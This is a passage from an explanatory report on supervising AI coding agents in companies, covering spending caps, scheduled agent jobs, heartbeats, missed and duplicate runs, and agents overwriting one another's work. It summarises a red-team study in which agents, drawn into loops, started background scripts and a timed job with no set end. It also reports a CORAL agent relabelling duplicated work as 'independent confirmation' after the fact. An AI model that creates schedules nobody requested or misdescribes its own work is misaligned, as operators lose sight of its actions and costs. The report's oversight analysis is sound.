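By late August Uber described a different system. Medisetty writes that the company now gives each engineer a single spending tier across all interactive coding tools, "to avoid imposing strict caps". Engineers get alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of their expected spending, and a manager can approve a higher tier. A counter in the terminal shows the running cost of each session. This system appears to have replaced the $1,500 caps, though Medisetty doesn't mention them.

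Uber made larger changes to the agents themselves. It tests models on its own past work and picks one for each kind of task according to cost, quality and reliability. For its code-review agent, the tests use real pull requests with known bugs. The company also set reasoning effort to medium by default and now shortens a session's context automatically at 400,000 tokens, even if the model can handle a million.

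Some of the savings came from keeping unnecessary text out of the context. In one comparison, an agent used 1.4 million tokens when it queried a wide database table directly for 50 rows. It used 900 tokens when it wrote a script that ran the query and returned only a summary. Savings on the other four queries ranged from 55% to 71%, which is probably a better guide to ordinary work.

Medisetty reports that the cost per session, with the model held constant, fell 52% from its June peak. That series begins only at the end of May, and any decline looks larger when measured from a peak. The 34% fall in cost per 1,000 requests mentioned earlier is also measured from a peak, which was in April according to *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026). Despite that article's title, the total bill did not fall, only the cost of each unit of work. All these figures come from Uber, and no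 outsider has checked them.

Uber's technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, credits engineering, not restricted access, for the improvement. However, the company introduced its caps in the months before June, as spending levelled off, so they may have helped too.

It is also unclear what Uber got for the money. In May its president, Andrew Macdonald, said it was very hard to link heavy AI use to an increase in useful features for customers. Rogelberg adds that Naga didn't say whether Uber was using more or less computing than earlier in the year.

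### Caps and leaderboards

The main objection to a personal cap is that it treats all spending alike. An engineer who reaches the cap on the 20th of the month, halfway through an important repair, has to stop, while a colleague can waste $1,400 without interruption. A runaway agent spending $12 an hour would take more than five days to reach Uber's $1,500 limit. A strict cap may also push people towards personal accounts, which the company can't monitor.

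Naga argues that efficiency is "an engineering problem rather than a budget problem". But cheaper work doesn't guarantee a smaller bill. According to a Bain & Company brief cited by Rogelberg, token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while token use grew by 450%. Together those changes would raise spending to 2.75 times its earlier level. Willison considers the $1,500 caps a rational response to overspending. A cap limits total spending, so it makes sense as a last resort behind tighter limits on each run.

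A usage leaderboard is much harder to defend. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon employees ran agents on meaningless tasks to climb one called KiroRank, and PC Gamer's *Amazon bins an internal AI leaderboard for its Kiro employees* describes pointless agents that used many tokens. Amazon shut the leaderboard down on 29 May. The company told Fortune that KiroRank was in beta, that only some employees used it, and that Amazon generally measures token use to understand cost and efficiency. An employee had built KiroRank, so it doesn't seem to have been a formal performance target.

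Such rankings have a reasonable motive, since a company that has paid for a new tool wants people to try it. But counting tokens rewards bad habits even among people who aren't trying to cheat. Under the earlier formula for input growth, one session of 100 requests uses 10.9 million input tokens, while two fresh sessions of 50 requests each use 5.9 million in total. An engineer who stays in one long session therefore scores almost twice as high for the same number of requests.

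A company that wants to encourage use could count how many people have tried the tool, or measure the cost of each finished task alongside its quality. People can game those measures too, for example by splitting one change into three, but nobody gains from leaving an agent running all night. Pointless runs also distort the records a company needs to set limits. If Oakmoor based its alerts on a month when staff were competing to use the most tokens, the thresholds would be too high to catch a real fault.

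## How are scheduled agent jobs found and supervised?

Spending limits contain a scheduled job that goes wrong, but they don't reveal that the job exists. When Deniz renamed a column in Oakmoor's orders database at 17:30, he needed a list of the jobs that would read it before morning. That list is harder to build than a list of agents, because jobs can be scheduled in places that nobody thinks of as an agent platform, and there is little to see between runs.

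### Where a timed job can live

The classic scheduler is cron, a Unix program that reads a list of commands and their start times. A line that begins `0 2 * * *` starts a command at 02:00 every day. The five fields are the minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week. Many newer schedulers use the same notation. A cron entry can start an agent in the same way it starts a backup.

| Where the job lives | Where to look | What is easy to miss |
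|---|---|---|
| Operating system | The cron list or task scheduler on each computer | Old servers that nobody logs into |
| Build pipeline | Schedule lines in the code repository | The exact start time |
| Supplier's cloud | The supplier's website, account by account | Jobs in colleagues' accounts |
| Desktop app | The app on each employee's computer | Computers the company does not manage |
| Open session | The session itself | Sessions running in the background |
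| A schedule the agent wrote | All of the above, plus the agent's own files and background processes | Jobs that no person asked for |

A build pipeline is software that tests and packages code, usually when someone changes it but sometimes on a timer. Its schedules are fairly easy to find because engineers can search the repository for them, but the file that sets a schedule may not give the exact start time. GitHub Next's *Schedule Syntax*, a guide to agent workflows from GitHub's research group, recommends writing "every 2 hours" and letting the software pick the minute, such as 53 minutes past the hour, so that jobs don't all start at once.

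### Claude Code's three kinds of timer

Claude Code's three kinds of scheduled task differ in who can see them and who can stop them:

| | Cloud task | Desktop task | Task in an open session |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it can run | Even when the user's computer is off | While the app is open and the computer is awake | While Claude Code is running and idle |
| Shortest interval | 1 hour | 1 hour in the form, less if the user asks Claude | 1 minute |
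| Time zone of a cron expression | UTC, unless it names another | Local | Local |
| Who can list the tasks | The account holder | The computer's user | The session's user |
| How to switch them off | One setting for the whole organisation | Pause each task, or quit the app | One setting on each computer |

An owner of a Team or Enterprise account can turn off cloud tasks for every member, which also stops existing tasks from running. But according to Anthropic, each task belongs to an individual's account and isn't shared with teammates, so the owner may have to ask members which tasks would stop.

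A scan of laptops could find desktop tasks, because each one has a folder with a file containing its name and instructions. The file doesn't include the schedule or show whether the task is active, and the folder stays on the disk after the user deletes the task, according to Anthropic. A scan would therefore show which tasks have existed, but someone would have to open the app to see which ones will run.

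An administrator can disable scheduled tasks in open sessions by setting `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_CRON` to 1 on the computers the company manages. This also stops tasks that are already waiting to run. To list scheduled tasks, the user has to ask inside the session. Recurring tasks are deleted automatically after seven days, which Anthropic says limits how long a forgotten one can run.

Some jobs have no timer. A cloud task can start when another program calls its web address or when something happens in a GitHub repository. A task with only those triggers has no next run time, so it would not appear in a list of tonight's jobs even if it were likely to run.

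### Heartbeats and what they cost

An exact schedule suits a job like the nightly report, which has a set time and a defined result. A heartbeat wakes an agent at regular intervals to check for work, such as new email to answer. According to OpenClaw's settings guide, the default interval is 30 minutes, or an hour with some kinds of login.

Heartbeats are easy to overlook. According to OpenClaw's documentation, exact schedules always create task records and heartbeats never do, so an inventory built from task records will miss every heartbeat, including those that lead to real work. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* explains that a heartbeat with nothing to report in the Hermes agent can end without sending a message, so the user may not see it either. A gateway log is a better place to look, since requests that arrive at the same two minutes of every hour probably come from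 a heartbeat.

A check that finds nothing still costs money because the model has to read its instructions and checklist first. If each check reads 20,000 tokens and runs every 30 minutes, the agent reads 960,000 tokens a day. At the earlier price of $3 per million tokens, that costs $2.88 a day or about $86 a month, nearly three times the budget for Oakmoor's nightly report. A five-minute cache would raise the daily cost to $3.60, since the stored text would expire before the next check and each check would add a new storage charge. A one-hour cache would reduce the daily cost to about 30 cents, provided the text stays the same.

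The size of each check can matter more than the interval. OpenClaw's heartbeats normally run in the agent's main session and include the whole conversation. In March 2026, Zhang (2026), a contributor to the project, added an option to start a fresh session each time, and said it cut each heartbeat from roughly 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 5,000. At 48 checks a day, that would reduce daily use from about 4.8 million tokens to at most 240,000, while checking half as often would only halve it. The disadvantage is that the agent can no longer refer to the conversation, and access to that conversation is one of the main reasons to use a heartbeat.

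Calling the model only when something has happened is even cheaper. OpenClaw skips the heartbeat if the checklist is empty. Claude Code can sometimes run a background script that watches for a change, which Anthropic says often uses fewer tokens than repeating a prompt.

### What a job register adds

An agent's inventory entry covers what the agent is and what it can reach. A job register records when it will next act and what should come of it. One agent may have several jobs, each with its own entry. Oakmoor's entry for the nightly report might add these fields:

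| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Next run | 6 December, 02:00 |
| Trigger | Timer only |
| Time zone | America/New_York |
| Expected duration | 5 to 15 minutes |
| Latest useful start | 07:00 |
| If the last run is still going | Skip this one |
| Expected output | One email to the managers with yesterday's date, sales total and number of orders |
| Credentials | Service account; database password expires on 31 March |
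| Expiry date | 31 December, unless the owner renews the job |
| If the owner leaves | Finance director takes over, or IT pauses the job |

The time zone needs its own field because the same cron expression can start jobs at different times. In New York, `0 9 * * 1-5` starts a Claude Code desktop task at 9:00 on weekdays. The same expression starts a cloud task at 4:00 in winter and 5:00 in summer, New York time, because Anthropic's cloud uses UTC. With local time, a job set for 02:30 in New York has no proper start time on the one night each March when clocks jump from 02:00 to 03:00.

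The last field matters because many jobs run under a person's account. Commits, messages and tickets from a Claude Code cloud task carry its owner's name. If the owner's GitHub connection lapses, the task skips its runs and turns off after 72 hours, according to Anthropic. So when an employee leaves, a job might stop without anyone noticing or keep running under that person's name. A service account avoids both outcomes because it belongs to the company, but it still needs a named owner.

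Commercial products supply part of such a register. Microsoft's *Scheduled Tasks*, a guide to its agent for IT operations, describes a list that shows each job's status, schedule, creator, last run, next run and number of completed runs. Users can also set an end date and a maximum number of runs. The list covers only one product and has no column for the expected output, and a job's creator may no longer be responsible for it.

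### Missed runs

Ordinary cron doesn't keep track of the jobs it starts. If the computer is off at 02:00, nothing runs and nothing records the gap.

Newer schedulers try to make up for missed runs, with mixed results. When a computer wakes, Claude Code's desktop app looks for runs missed in the past seven days and starts only the most recent one. If Oakmoor's daily report ran on a laptop that had been shut for six days, the managers would get one report and five days would have none. Anthropic also warns that a task set for 9:00 might run at 23:00. If the run started after midnight, it would report "yesterday's sales" for the wrong day. The instructions should therefore name the date the run is for, or tell the agent how to work it out.

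Some late runs aren't worth starting. Kubernetes is a widely used system that runs programs across many machines. In its manual, *CronJob* gives the example of a twice-daily backup that may start up to eight hours late but no later. Without such a deadline, Kubernetes counts runs that fall due while a job is paused as missed and starts them as soon as someone resumes the job. An engineer who pauses the report overnight and resumes it at noon could send the managers an unexpected email.

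### Double runs

Suppose a scheduler sends the signal to start a job and then crashes before recording that it did. When it restarts, it can't determine whether the job began. If it sends the signal again, the job may run twice, and if it doesn't, the job may not run at all.

Google Cloud promises that its scheduling service will start each job "at least once" and warns that in rare cases a job may run several times. For its internal service, Google generally prefers to skip a run rather than risk a double one. Davidovič explains in *Distributed Periodic Scheduling with Cron* that a job's owner can usually recover from a skipped run but can't take back a newsletter that was sent twice. A clean-up that runs every five minutes can miss a run, but a monthly payroll can't, so no rule fits every job.

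Google's service reduces both risks by recording each launch in several places:

1. Three copies of the scheduler normally run at once, and only one of them, the leader, starts jobs.
2. Before starting a job, the leader tells the other copies and waits until a majority have the message.
3. The leader starts the job under a name chosen in advance, which includes the scheduled time.
4. When the launch is complete, the leader tells the other copies again.
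5. If the leader fails, another copy takes over, looks up the names of any unfinished launches and starts only the jobs that are missing.

The scheduled time in the name matters most for short, frequent jobs. Without it, the new leader might be unable to determine whether a completed job was the latest run or an earlier one.

Even so, a company should make its jobs safe to repeat, which engineers call idempotence. Deleting temporary files is already safe to repeat, but sending a report isn't. Oakmoor could label each report with the date it covers and have the email tool refuse to send a second one with the same label. Comparing the emails' text would not work, because an agent rarely writes the same email twice. The check should be in the email tool and not only in the agent's instructions, because an agent told to check for duplicates may sometimes fail to.

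### An hourly job that takes 70 minutes

A job can also collide with its own previous run. Kubernetes offers three rules for this, called Allow, Forbid and Replace. Suppose an hourly job starts at 09:00 and takes 70 minutes:

| Rule | What happens to the 10:00 run | Longer-term result |
|---|---|---|
| Allow (the default) | It starts while the first is still going | Two runs overlap for ten minutes of every hour |
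| Forbid, no start deadline | It can start late, at 10:10 | About six runs in seven hours |
| Forbid, five-minute start deadline | Kubernetes skips it | One run every two hours |
| Replace | It starts, and Kubernetes stops the first | No run ever finishes |

Replace makes sense when only the newest result matters and most runs finish in time. Here it would be the worst choice, because the company would pay for an hour of tokens every hour and get nothing. For an agent that changes files or contacts customers, Forbid is usually safest, with an alert if the scheduler skips several runs in a row. Agents' running times vary, so a job that normally takes 40 minutes may sometimes take 70.

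Claude Code's desktop app also skips a run if the previous one is still going, and records the reason in its history. Cloud tasks triggered by GitHub events instead start a new session for each event, so two quick updates to one pull request produce two independent runs.

These rules cover only repeated runs of one job. If Ruth and Tomasz each schedule an agent to tidy the same support tickets, Kubernetes will let both run at once. To avoid working on the same tickets at the same time, the agents need a way to claim them, such as a lease.

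### A job that runs but produces nothing

A job can start on time, finish without an error and still not do its work. Anthropic says that "Succeeded" on a cloud task means only that the session ended without a reported failure. If the agent couldn't reach an email service, for example, that appears in the transcript but not in the status. A run can also stop at 02:00 to ask for permission and wait until someone answers.

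Davidovič suggests that owners set up independent monitoring of a job's effect. At Oakmoor, a small program could look in a manager's mailbox at 03:00 for a report with yesterday's date and alert the head of sales if there isn't one. The check has to run late enough to allow for a late start as well as the run itself. For example, Claude Code delays recurring session tasks by up to 30 minutes to spread the load, so a check at 02:15 could raise false alarms. The checking program should also use a different scheduler from the report, or one outage could stop both.

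That check would still have passed the inflated sales figure, because an email did arrive. A better check would recalculate the total with a fixed database query and compare it with the report. After Deniz renamed the column, the fixed query would have stopped with an error, whereas the agent found a similar column and carried on.

Most heartbeats should produce nothing, so they need another approach. The software can record when the last check finished and send an alert when two checks in a row are missing.

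### Schedules that agents write themselves

An agent with access to a command line can create its own timers. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, report on a two-week study, under way in February 2026, in which twenty researchers tried to make OpenClaw agents misbehave. In one part of it, a researcher made four attempts to draw agents into endless loops:

| Request | What the agents did | How long it lasted |
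|---|---|---|
| Check for changed files until nothing changes | Waited longer between checks, then stopped | About 3 minutes |
| Keep writing the time to a file and check that it stays current | Started two background scripts and reported that setup was complete | No set end |
| Compare notes with another agent | One agent took its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, then ended the exchange | About 6 minutes |
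| Reply to each other's messages with a thought and a question | Kept talking, and one agent set up a timed job to check for new messages | At least 9 days for the conversation; no set end for the job |

The nine-day conversation had used about 60,000 tokens by the time the researchers wrote it up. The heartbeat described above, at 20,000 tokens per check, reaches that total in three checks. The 60,000 figure may leave out the earlier messages that a model rereads with each reply, which would make the bill higher, but a spending alert might well have missed the conversation either way. The two background scripts could be even harder to notice, because a simple script that updates a file needn't call a model and so wouldn't appear in a gateway's log.

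The researchers were trying to cause loops, and both agents in these tests used the same model, Kimi K2.5, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary work. The agents in the study rarely set up schedules without detailed instructions. Scheduled tasks also frequently failed to start because of software bugs, some of which a later version of OpenClaw fixed.

Someone therefore has to look for new schedules on the machines where agents run. A nightly program could compare each machine's cron list, background processes and heartbeat file with the job register and report anything extra. Claude Code creates many of its session tasks through the `CronCreate` tool, so a company whose traces include tool names can get an alert as soon as an agent uses it. These checks also matter for security. *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a corrupted schedule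 entry can keep firing in later sessions.

### Self-scheduling or an outside supervisor?

In Claude Code's self-paced loops, the model chooses a wait of one minute to one hour before the next run. If it ends a run without choosing, Claude Code wakes it once more about 20 minutes later, and if it still doesn't choose, the loop ends. This is sensible for a temporary task but poorly suited to a job that has to run every night.

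In *The AI Codebase Maturity Model*, Anderson (2026) of IBM Research describes relying on built-in timers like these to run coding agents around the clock. Anderson would wake up to find every agent had been idle for hours. Some had stopped to ask for permission, some had hit usage limits or lost their instructions when their context filled up, and some loops had simply stopped.

Anderson then built Hive, which leaves the timing to the operating system. The agents wait for instructions, and ordinary software decides when to wake them:

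- Every 10 seconds, it checks whether an agent's program has crashed.
- Every 20 minutes, it checks that each agent has recently updated a file to show it is active. If not, it stops and restarts the agent.
- Every 5 minutes, it counts the waiting work and adjusts the schedule. The agent that looks for new problems runs every 10 minutes when more than 20 items are waiting, and every 30 minutes when there are two or fewer.
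- After a set number of failed restarts, it calls a person.

Anderson reports that this eliminated the earlier failures, and that in its first week Hive closed at least 36 issues without causing a production incident. This is one developer's account of a system only days old, and it gives no count of failures before and after the change. The argument for the design is stronger than the evidence, because a stalled agent can't restart itself but a separate program can restart it. The separate program can fail too, which is why Google runs several copies of its scheduler. Oakmoor would probably need only one copy, plus an outside check that the expected results arrive.

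Hive also restarts its agents' sessions every six days, because Claude Code's loops expire after seven. This keeps wanted jobs running, but it also keeps forgotten jobs running that the expiry would have stopped. A company that renews loops automatically should check before each renewal that the job's expiry date in the register hasn't passed.

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a middle course in which an agent can create its own reminders and recurring tasks, but a separate process starts them and limits how much they do. The default limits are 20 cycles of unattended work and 500,000 tokens an hour. Once the agent reaches either limit, the process skips further jobs until the hourly window moves on.

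Those limits still allow 480 cycles and 12 million tokens a day, which would cost $36 at $3 per million input tokens. They would stop a sudden runaway but not the nine-day conversation, which averaged fewer than 300 tokens an hour. They could also make the scheduler skip a report due at 02:00 if an unimportant check had used all 20 cycles by 01:50. Reserving part of each hour's allowance for jobs in the register would at least protect the jobs people are expecting. Brady ran one copy of the system for 23 days with one operator, so there is little evidence on how the limits work in a busy company.

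## How often do agents duplicate or overwrite one another's work?

There seems to be no measurement of how often agents duplicate or overwrite one another's work in ordinary companies. The best figures come from public code repositories. In one sample of pull requests open at the same time, about one in five pairs from the same coding product had a textual conflict, meaning that Git, the program most software teams use to combine changes, could not merge them. There is much less evidence on duplicate work.

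### Six kinds of interference

| Kind | Example | Does anything flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate work | Ruth's and Tomasz's agents both fix the delivery dates | Usually not |
| Textual conflict | One agent edits a file that another has deleted | Yes, Git stops the merge |
| Semantic conflict | One agent makes a function require an extra input, and another adds a call without it | Sometimes, if a compiler or test catches it |
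| Undoing another's change | An agent saves its old copy of a price list over another agent's corrections | Rarely |
| Acting on outdated information | A sales agent promises a customer the last helmet, which another agent sold ten minutes ago | Rarely, until the customer complains |
| Competing for a shared resource | Two agents test their changes on one server, or use up one limit on requests per minute | Often, as an error or a long wait |

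The function example comes from Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*. They call it a build conflict because the combined code won't compile. They use "semantic conflict" for code that compiles but behaves wrongly, like Deniz's date range. The company finds out about a build conflict when it compiles the code, but may not notice a semantic conflict until later.

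Outdated information causes many of the other problems. An agent might read a file at 10:00, work for half an hour and then write its changes without accounting for edits made in the meantime. If each agent has its own copy of the code, Git compares the copies at the end and reports any conflicts. If the agents share a folder, the later save may replace the earlier one.

Giving agents separate copies of the files doesn't prevent overwriting if the program that combines the copies keeps only the newest version of each file. Cho and Lee (2026) combined two agents' work this way in one comparison in *AgentRoom*, and the second agent's main server file replaced the first's without warning.

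### The odds of a collision

Some overlap would happen by chance even if agents had no favourite files. Suppose *N* agents each choose one of *K* files, independently and with equal chances. The second agent avoids the first one's file with probability 1 − 1/*K*, the third avoids both earlier choices with probability 1 − 2/*K*, and so on. Cho and Lee multiply these together and subtract the result from 1 to get the chance that at least two agents pick the same file:

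1 − (1 − 0/*K*) × (1 − 1/*K*) × … × (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*)

If each agent picks one file at random, the chance that at least two pick the same file is 1 − 4/5, or 20%, with two agents and five files. With four agents and twenty files, it is 1 − (19/20 × 18/20 × 17/20), or 27%. The second group has twice as many files per agent but a higher chance of collision, because four agents form six pairs and two agents form only one. With ten agents and a hundred files, the chance is 37%.

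The formula applies only when each agent edits one file, but most real tasks need several. If two agents each edit three of twenty files at random, the chance that they share at least one is 40%.

Cho and Lee describe the formula as a lower bound, because a shared task and workspace push agents towards the same choices. Suppose two agents each choose one of five files to start with, and each has a 60% chance of choosing the main server file and a 10% chance of choosing each of the others. The chance of a collision is then 0.6² + 4 × 0.1², or 40%, compared with 20% if all five files were equally likely. Agents built on the same model and given similar prompts are likely to share preferences like this.

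*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes duplicated work in a system where an agent called the Advisor normally gives each of three workers a different experiment. In one test, the researchers withheld the Advisor's instructions from the workers. The Advisor had proposed three different features for a program that reads XML, a common data format, but all three workers built the same feature, and none improved the program's score. In each of the test's other two runs, all three workers also chose the same feature at some point. The researchers selected these episodes from long runs, so they don't show how often workers duplicate one another's work.

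The formula can also overstate the risk, because agents with different jobs may rarely touch the same files, and two agents can often safely edit different parts of one file.

### Two features built twice

Zhang and colleagues also examined a run of CORAL, a rival system in which agents choose their own experiments and share results and notes. Four agents were rewriting libexpat, a library for reading XML, in assembly language. Two of them, A and B, started from equivalent code and submitted these changes:

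| Minutes since the first of these submissions | Agent | Feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | Reject duplicate attributes | 8.74 |
| 2 | B | Reject duplicate attributes | 8.74 |
| 10 | A | Check reserved prefixes | 9.79 |
| 13 | B | Check reserved prefixes | 9.79 |

The two versions of the first feature were almost identical, down to the name of a helper function. B had checked the shared log only at the start of its session, before A submitted its version. Both agents later noticed the overlap, and B filed its version as an "independent confirmation".

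They then chose the same next feature. This time B posted a note claiming it, to keep the others off it. A had last listed the notes before B posted the claim, so it went ahead with the feature too.

CORAL marked both of B's submissions as improvements because it compared each one with the version it was built on rather than with the best version so far. A manager counting improvements would have seen four, although the project gained only two features.

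The researchers chose this episode, from a run of 290 scored attempts, to illustrate a weakness in a competitor to their own system. It shows that a posted claim can fail if agents don't have to check for it before starting, but not how often that happens.

### Sub-agents that overwrite each other

In a larger study, *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 354 programming tasks to Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, and let each main agent decide when to start sub-agents. They then read the records of all 1,062 runs, labelling and counting the coordination failures across each whole run. Two people labelled each run independently and mostly agreed.

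At least one failure occurred in 650 runs, and there were 804 failures in total. Concurrent writes accounted for 213 of them, including 120 cases in which an agent overwrote work meant for delivery and 42 collisions in a single file. One run can have several failure labels, so at most 20% of all runs had a concurrent-write problem and at most 11% had an overwritten deliverable.

Overwriting was fairly common in these runs, even though they all had a coordinator that could have given every sub-agent its own files. Most of the tasks were very large, such as rebuilding a whole program, so the rates may be lower for everyday repairs.

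The parallel runs weren't usually faster either. Among the 366 cases that an agent solved both with and without sub-agents, the run with sub-agents finished first in only 28%. Overwriting was one of several reasons. Main agents also divided work badly or stopped sub-agents too early.

### Overlapping pull requests

The main evidence on agents started by different people, which have no coordinator, comes from GitHub. Xu and colleagues studied 33,596 pull requests that five coding products submitted to 2,807 popular projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Of these pull requests, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's pull request in the same project.

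Two pull requests can overlap even if the agents worked on different days, because a pull request stays open while it waits for review. Ten of the busiest projects accounted for 91.4% of all overlapping pairs, and only 40.2% of the projects had any overlap.

To find out how many pairs of pull requests clashed, the researchers took one pair from each of 625 projects where the same product had written both, and one from each of the 122 projects with overlapping work by two products. They tried to merge each pair with Git. Some of the code was no longer available, which left 716 pairs to test.

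| | Same product | Two products |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tested | 601 | 115 |
| Pairs with a textual conflict | 119 (19.8%) | 48 (41.7%) |

The same three researchers later examined whether different agents, such as Cursor and Codex, work together worse than two copies of Codex do. They decided against claiming that they do in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026).

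One reason is that projects that use two products may differ from projects that use one, for instance by being busier or having more contributors. In the 60 projects with a testable pair of each kind, the conflict rate was 28.3% for same-product pairs and 43.3% for two-product pairs. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time, which is too often to rule out chance.

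The mix of products also matters. Some products' pull requests conflict with each other more often than others' do, and these products may appear more often in the mixed pairs. The researchers calculated from each product's own conflict rate that the mixed pairs should conflict 37.4% of the time even if mixing itself added no conflicts. That accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between 19.8% and 41.7%.

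The same-product figure is the better guide to public projects in that period, because only 0.5% of overlapping pairs involved two products. It applies to a single pair, though. If a pull request is open alongside five others, each with an independent 20% chance of conflicting with it, the chance of at least one conflict is 67%.

Some of these conflicts also have little to do with agents working at the same time. In 79 of the 167 conflicting pairs, the two agents had not changed any of the same files. Suppose Ruth's agent starts from Monday's code and edits the checkout page. Tomasz's agent works on something else, starting from Thursday's code, which includes a colleague's Wednesday change to the checkout page. Git may report a conflict between the two agents' branches because the edit by Ruth's agent conflicts with the colleague's change.

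Subramanian and colleagues tested this by rebuilding the pairs with only each agent's own edits. They could rebuild 48 of the 79 pairs, and all 48 merged cleanly. Old code is a common problem even for a single agent. In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) tested each agent pull request against its target branch, and about 28% conflicted, according to Xu and colleagues.

In both lines of work, larger changes conflicted more. Among merged pairs that shared at least one source file, Subramanian and colleagues found conflicts in 10.3% of those with up to 1,000 changed lines and 34.3% of those with more than 20,000.

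Many of the conflicts were also more serious than two edits to the same line. In Xu and colleagues' sample, 27% of the conflicts Git reported arose because one side had changed a file that the other had deleted, and another 15% arose because both sides had created a file with the same name but different contents. Resolving these conflicts requires understanding what each agent was trying to do.

These tests don't count semantic conflicts, because nobody compiled or ran the merged code. Benchmarks don't show how often such conflicts occur either. *Claim Plane* (2026) describes CooperBench, a benchmark that gives two agents features that may each work alone but not together. Like the paired tasks that Mediratta and colleagues built, it measures how well agents cope with conflicts that researchers arranged.

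### How much work do agents duplicate?

Git can't show how often agents duplicate one another's work, because two agents can solve the same problem in different files. Subramanian and colleagues found 6,945 pairs of pull requests with nearly identical titles, and 79.6% of the pairs had no changed file in common. A check for shared files would miss those pairs, though similar titles don't prove that the work was the same.

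Reviewers' reasons for rejecting a pull request are more direct evidence. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) read 600 rejected pull requests by agents and classed 142, nearly a quarter, as duplicates of work in another pull request. Their definition is broad and includes a case where a maintainer closed a pull request because a newer one combined several related changes, which may have been tidying up rather than repeated effort.

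*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) looked only at rejected bug fixes and found that reviewers closed 5.9% of them because another pull request or a better alternative replaced them. The two studies used different samples and categories, so the true share of duplicates among rejected work could easily lie between their figures.

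Both percentages leave out accepted work. About 71% of the pull requests in the collection that Ehsani and colleagues used were merged. If a quarter of the rest were duplicates, they would make up about 7% of the total. This estimate is rough because the sample was balanced across the five products rather than matched to each one's share of the collection.

Bug reports give a far lower figure. Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, started with 22,848 closed issues (problem reports and requests) from 21 open-source projects. They identified 944 that concerned multi-agent systems and classed four of those as task duplication. One of the four was titled "Agents work twice in every run".

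Four in 944 is a share of complaints, so it is weak evidence of how often agents repeat work. Nobody recorded how many runs took place without a complaint, and one report can describe a fault that affects thousands of runs. People also report only what they notice, and a duplicate that finishes successfully is easy to miss.

The classification lowers the count further because Rehman and colleagues recorded only one problem per issue. Their largest group of coordination problems, with 62 issues, covers failed handovers between agents, which they say can also lead to duplication. Also, if two Oakmoor employees start the same repair, neither has a reason to report a bug to the makers of the agent software.

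Pull requests are also an incomplete record. As Sarkar pointed out, they leave out abandoned duplicates, such as the delivery fix that Tomasz deleted. They don't show files that one agent overwrote before anybody saved a version, or time agents spent waiting for a test server.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found no visible reason for the decision in 33.1% of a sample of 353 rejected pull requests. Some of those may also have been duplicates.

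### Repetition on purpose

Some repetition is useful. Li and colleagues found that sub-agents could help by trying alternative solutions or by independently checking the main agent's work. Oakmoor might have two agents calculate the month's refunds separately and ask a person to look into any difference, but it would not want both agents to pay the refunds.

A second attempt helps only if it can find something the first one missed. On 100 bug-fixing problems in Li and colleagues' study, Codex solved 71 with sub-agents and 71 without. Each setup solved nine that the other didn't, so together they solved 80. If their failures had been independent, the total would have been about 92. When one attempt at a problem fails, the next tends to fail too, especially when the same model makes both.

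The two attempts together used about 3.5 times as many tokens as the single attempt without sub-agents. Someone also has to identify the right answer when the attempts disagree. The benchmark had tests for this, but a company may have none for a sales forecast or a legal summary.

B's "independent confirmation" in CORAL had little value as a check. An automatic evaluator had already scored A's version, and B's nearly identical code received the same score. B also described its work as confirmation only after discovering the overlap.

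A planned check and an accidental duplicate can look the same in a log, because both appear as two runs with similar instructions and results. Whoever orders a check should therefore label the second run as a check before it starts and record who will compare the results. Without that label, Oakmoor's finance team might cancel a useful check as waste or mistake an accidental duplicate for a planned check.

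## Which coordination methods prevent duplication and conflict?

Duplicate work and conflicting changes need different remedies. To avoid duplicating work, an agent has to find out before it starts whether another agent is doing or has done the task. To avoid conflicts, agents on different tasks have to keep their changes from damaging one another's work. Course slides from UT Austin give a rule of thumb that any method of claiming a task will work if two agents can't both claim it, and that any method of keeping their files separate will work too. This rule is useful, but it doesn't cover agents that stall after claiming a task, tasks that are already finished, or changes that merge cleanly but fail when combined.

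### A planner that divides the work

A planner is an agent that splits a job into tasks and decides who does each one. Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026), in *The Agent Board*, describe one that works through a shared table of tasks:

1. The planner writes a task for each step of the job, stating what the step must produce and which steps have to come first.
2. When the earlier steps are finished, the planner assigns the task to a worker and marks it ready.
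3. The worker does the task and records the result.
4. A reviewer accepts the result or sends it back with a note of what is missing.

Only the planner assigns tasks, so two workers should never take the same one. Their tasks may still require changes to the same file, so the planner also has to assign tasks that change different files or give each worker its own copy.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, adopted planner agents in early 2026. Its agents had at first chosen their own work as equals, but Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that they avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. In the final design, a planner can pass part of a job to sub-planners. Each worker does one task in its own copy of the code and reports only to the planner that requested it. The system built an experimental web browser in about a week, and at its peak it saved roughly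 1,000 sets of changes an hour. Cursor doesn't report how much work its agents duplicated before or after the change, so the evidence for this design is its engineers' judgment that it worked.

Having a main agent plan and delegate work can be expensive. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested current coding agents on ten long tasks, with and without an instruction to use sub-agents. With the instruction, Codex's average time fell from 27 minutes to 20, but its cost rose from $9.01 to $25.80 and its success rate stayed at 72%. Claude Code became slightly slower and cost about 50% more. On one task, its main agent spent 73% of the time waiting for sub-agents. The sub-agents also repeated parts of one another's investigations because the main agent hadn't told them what the others were doing.

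A planner also can't divide work that isn't sent to it. Ruth and Tomasz each gave the delivery-date fault to a different agent, and neither request went through a planner.

### Exclusive claims

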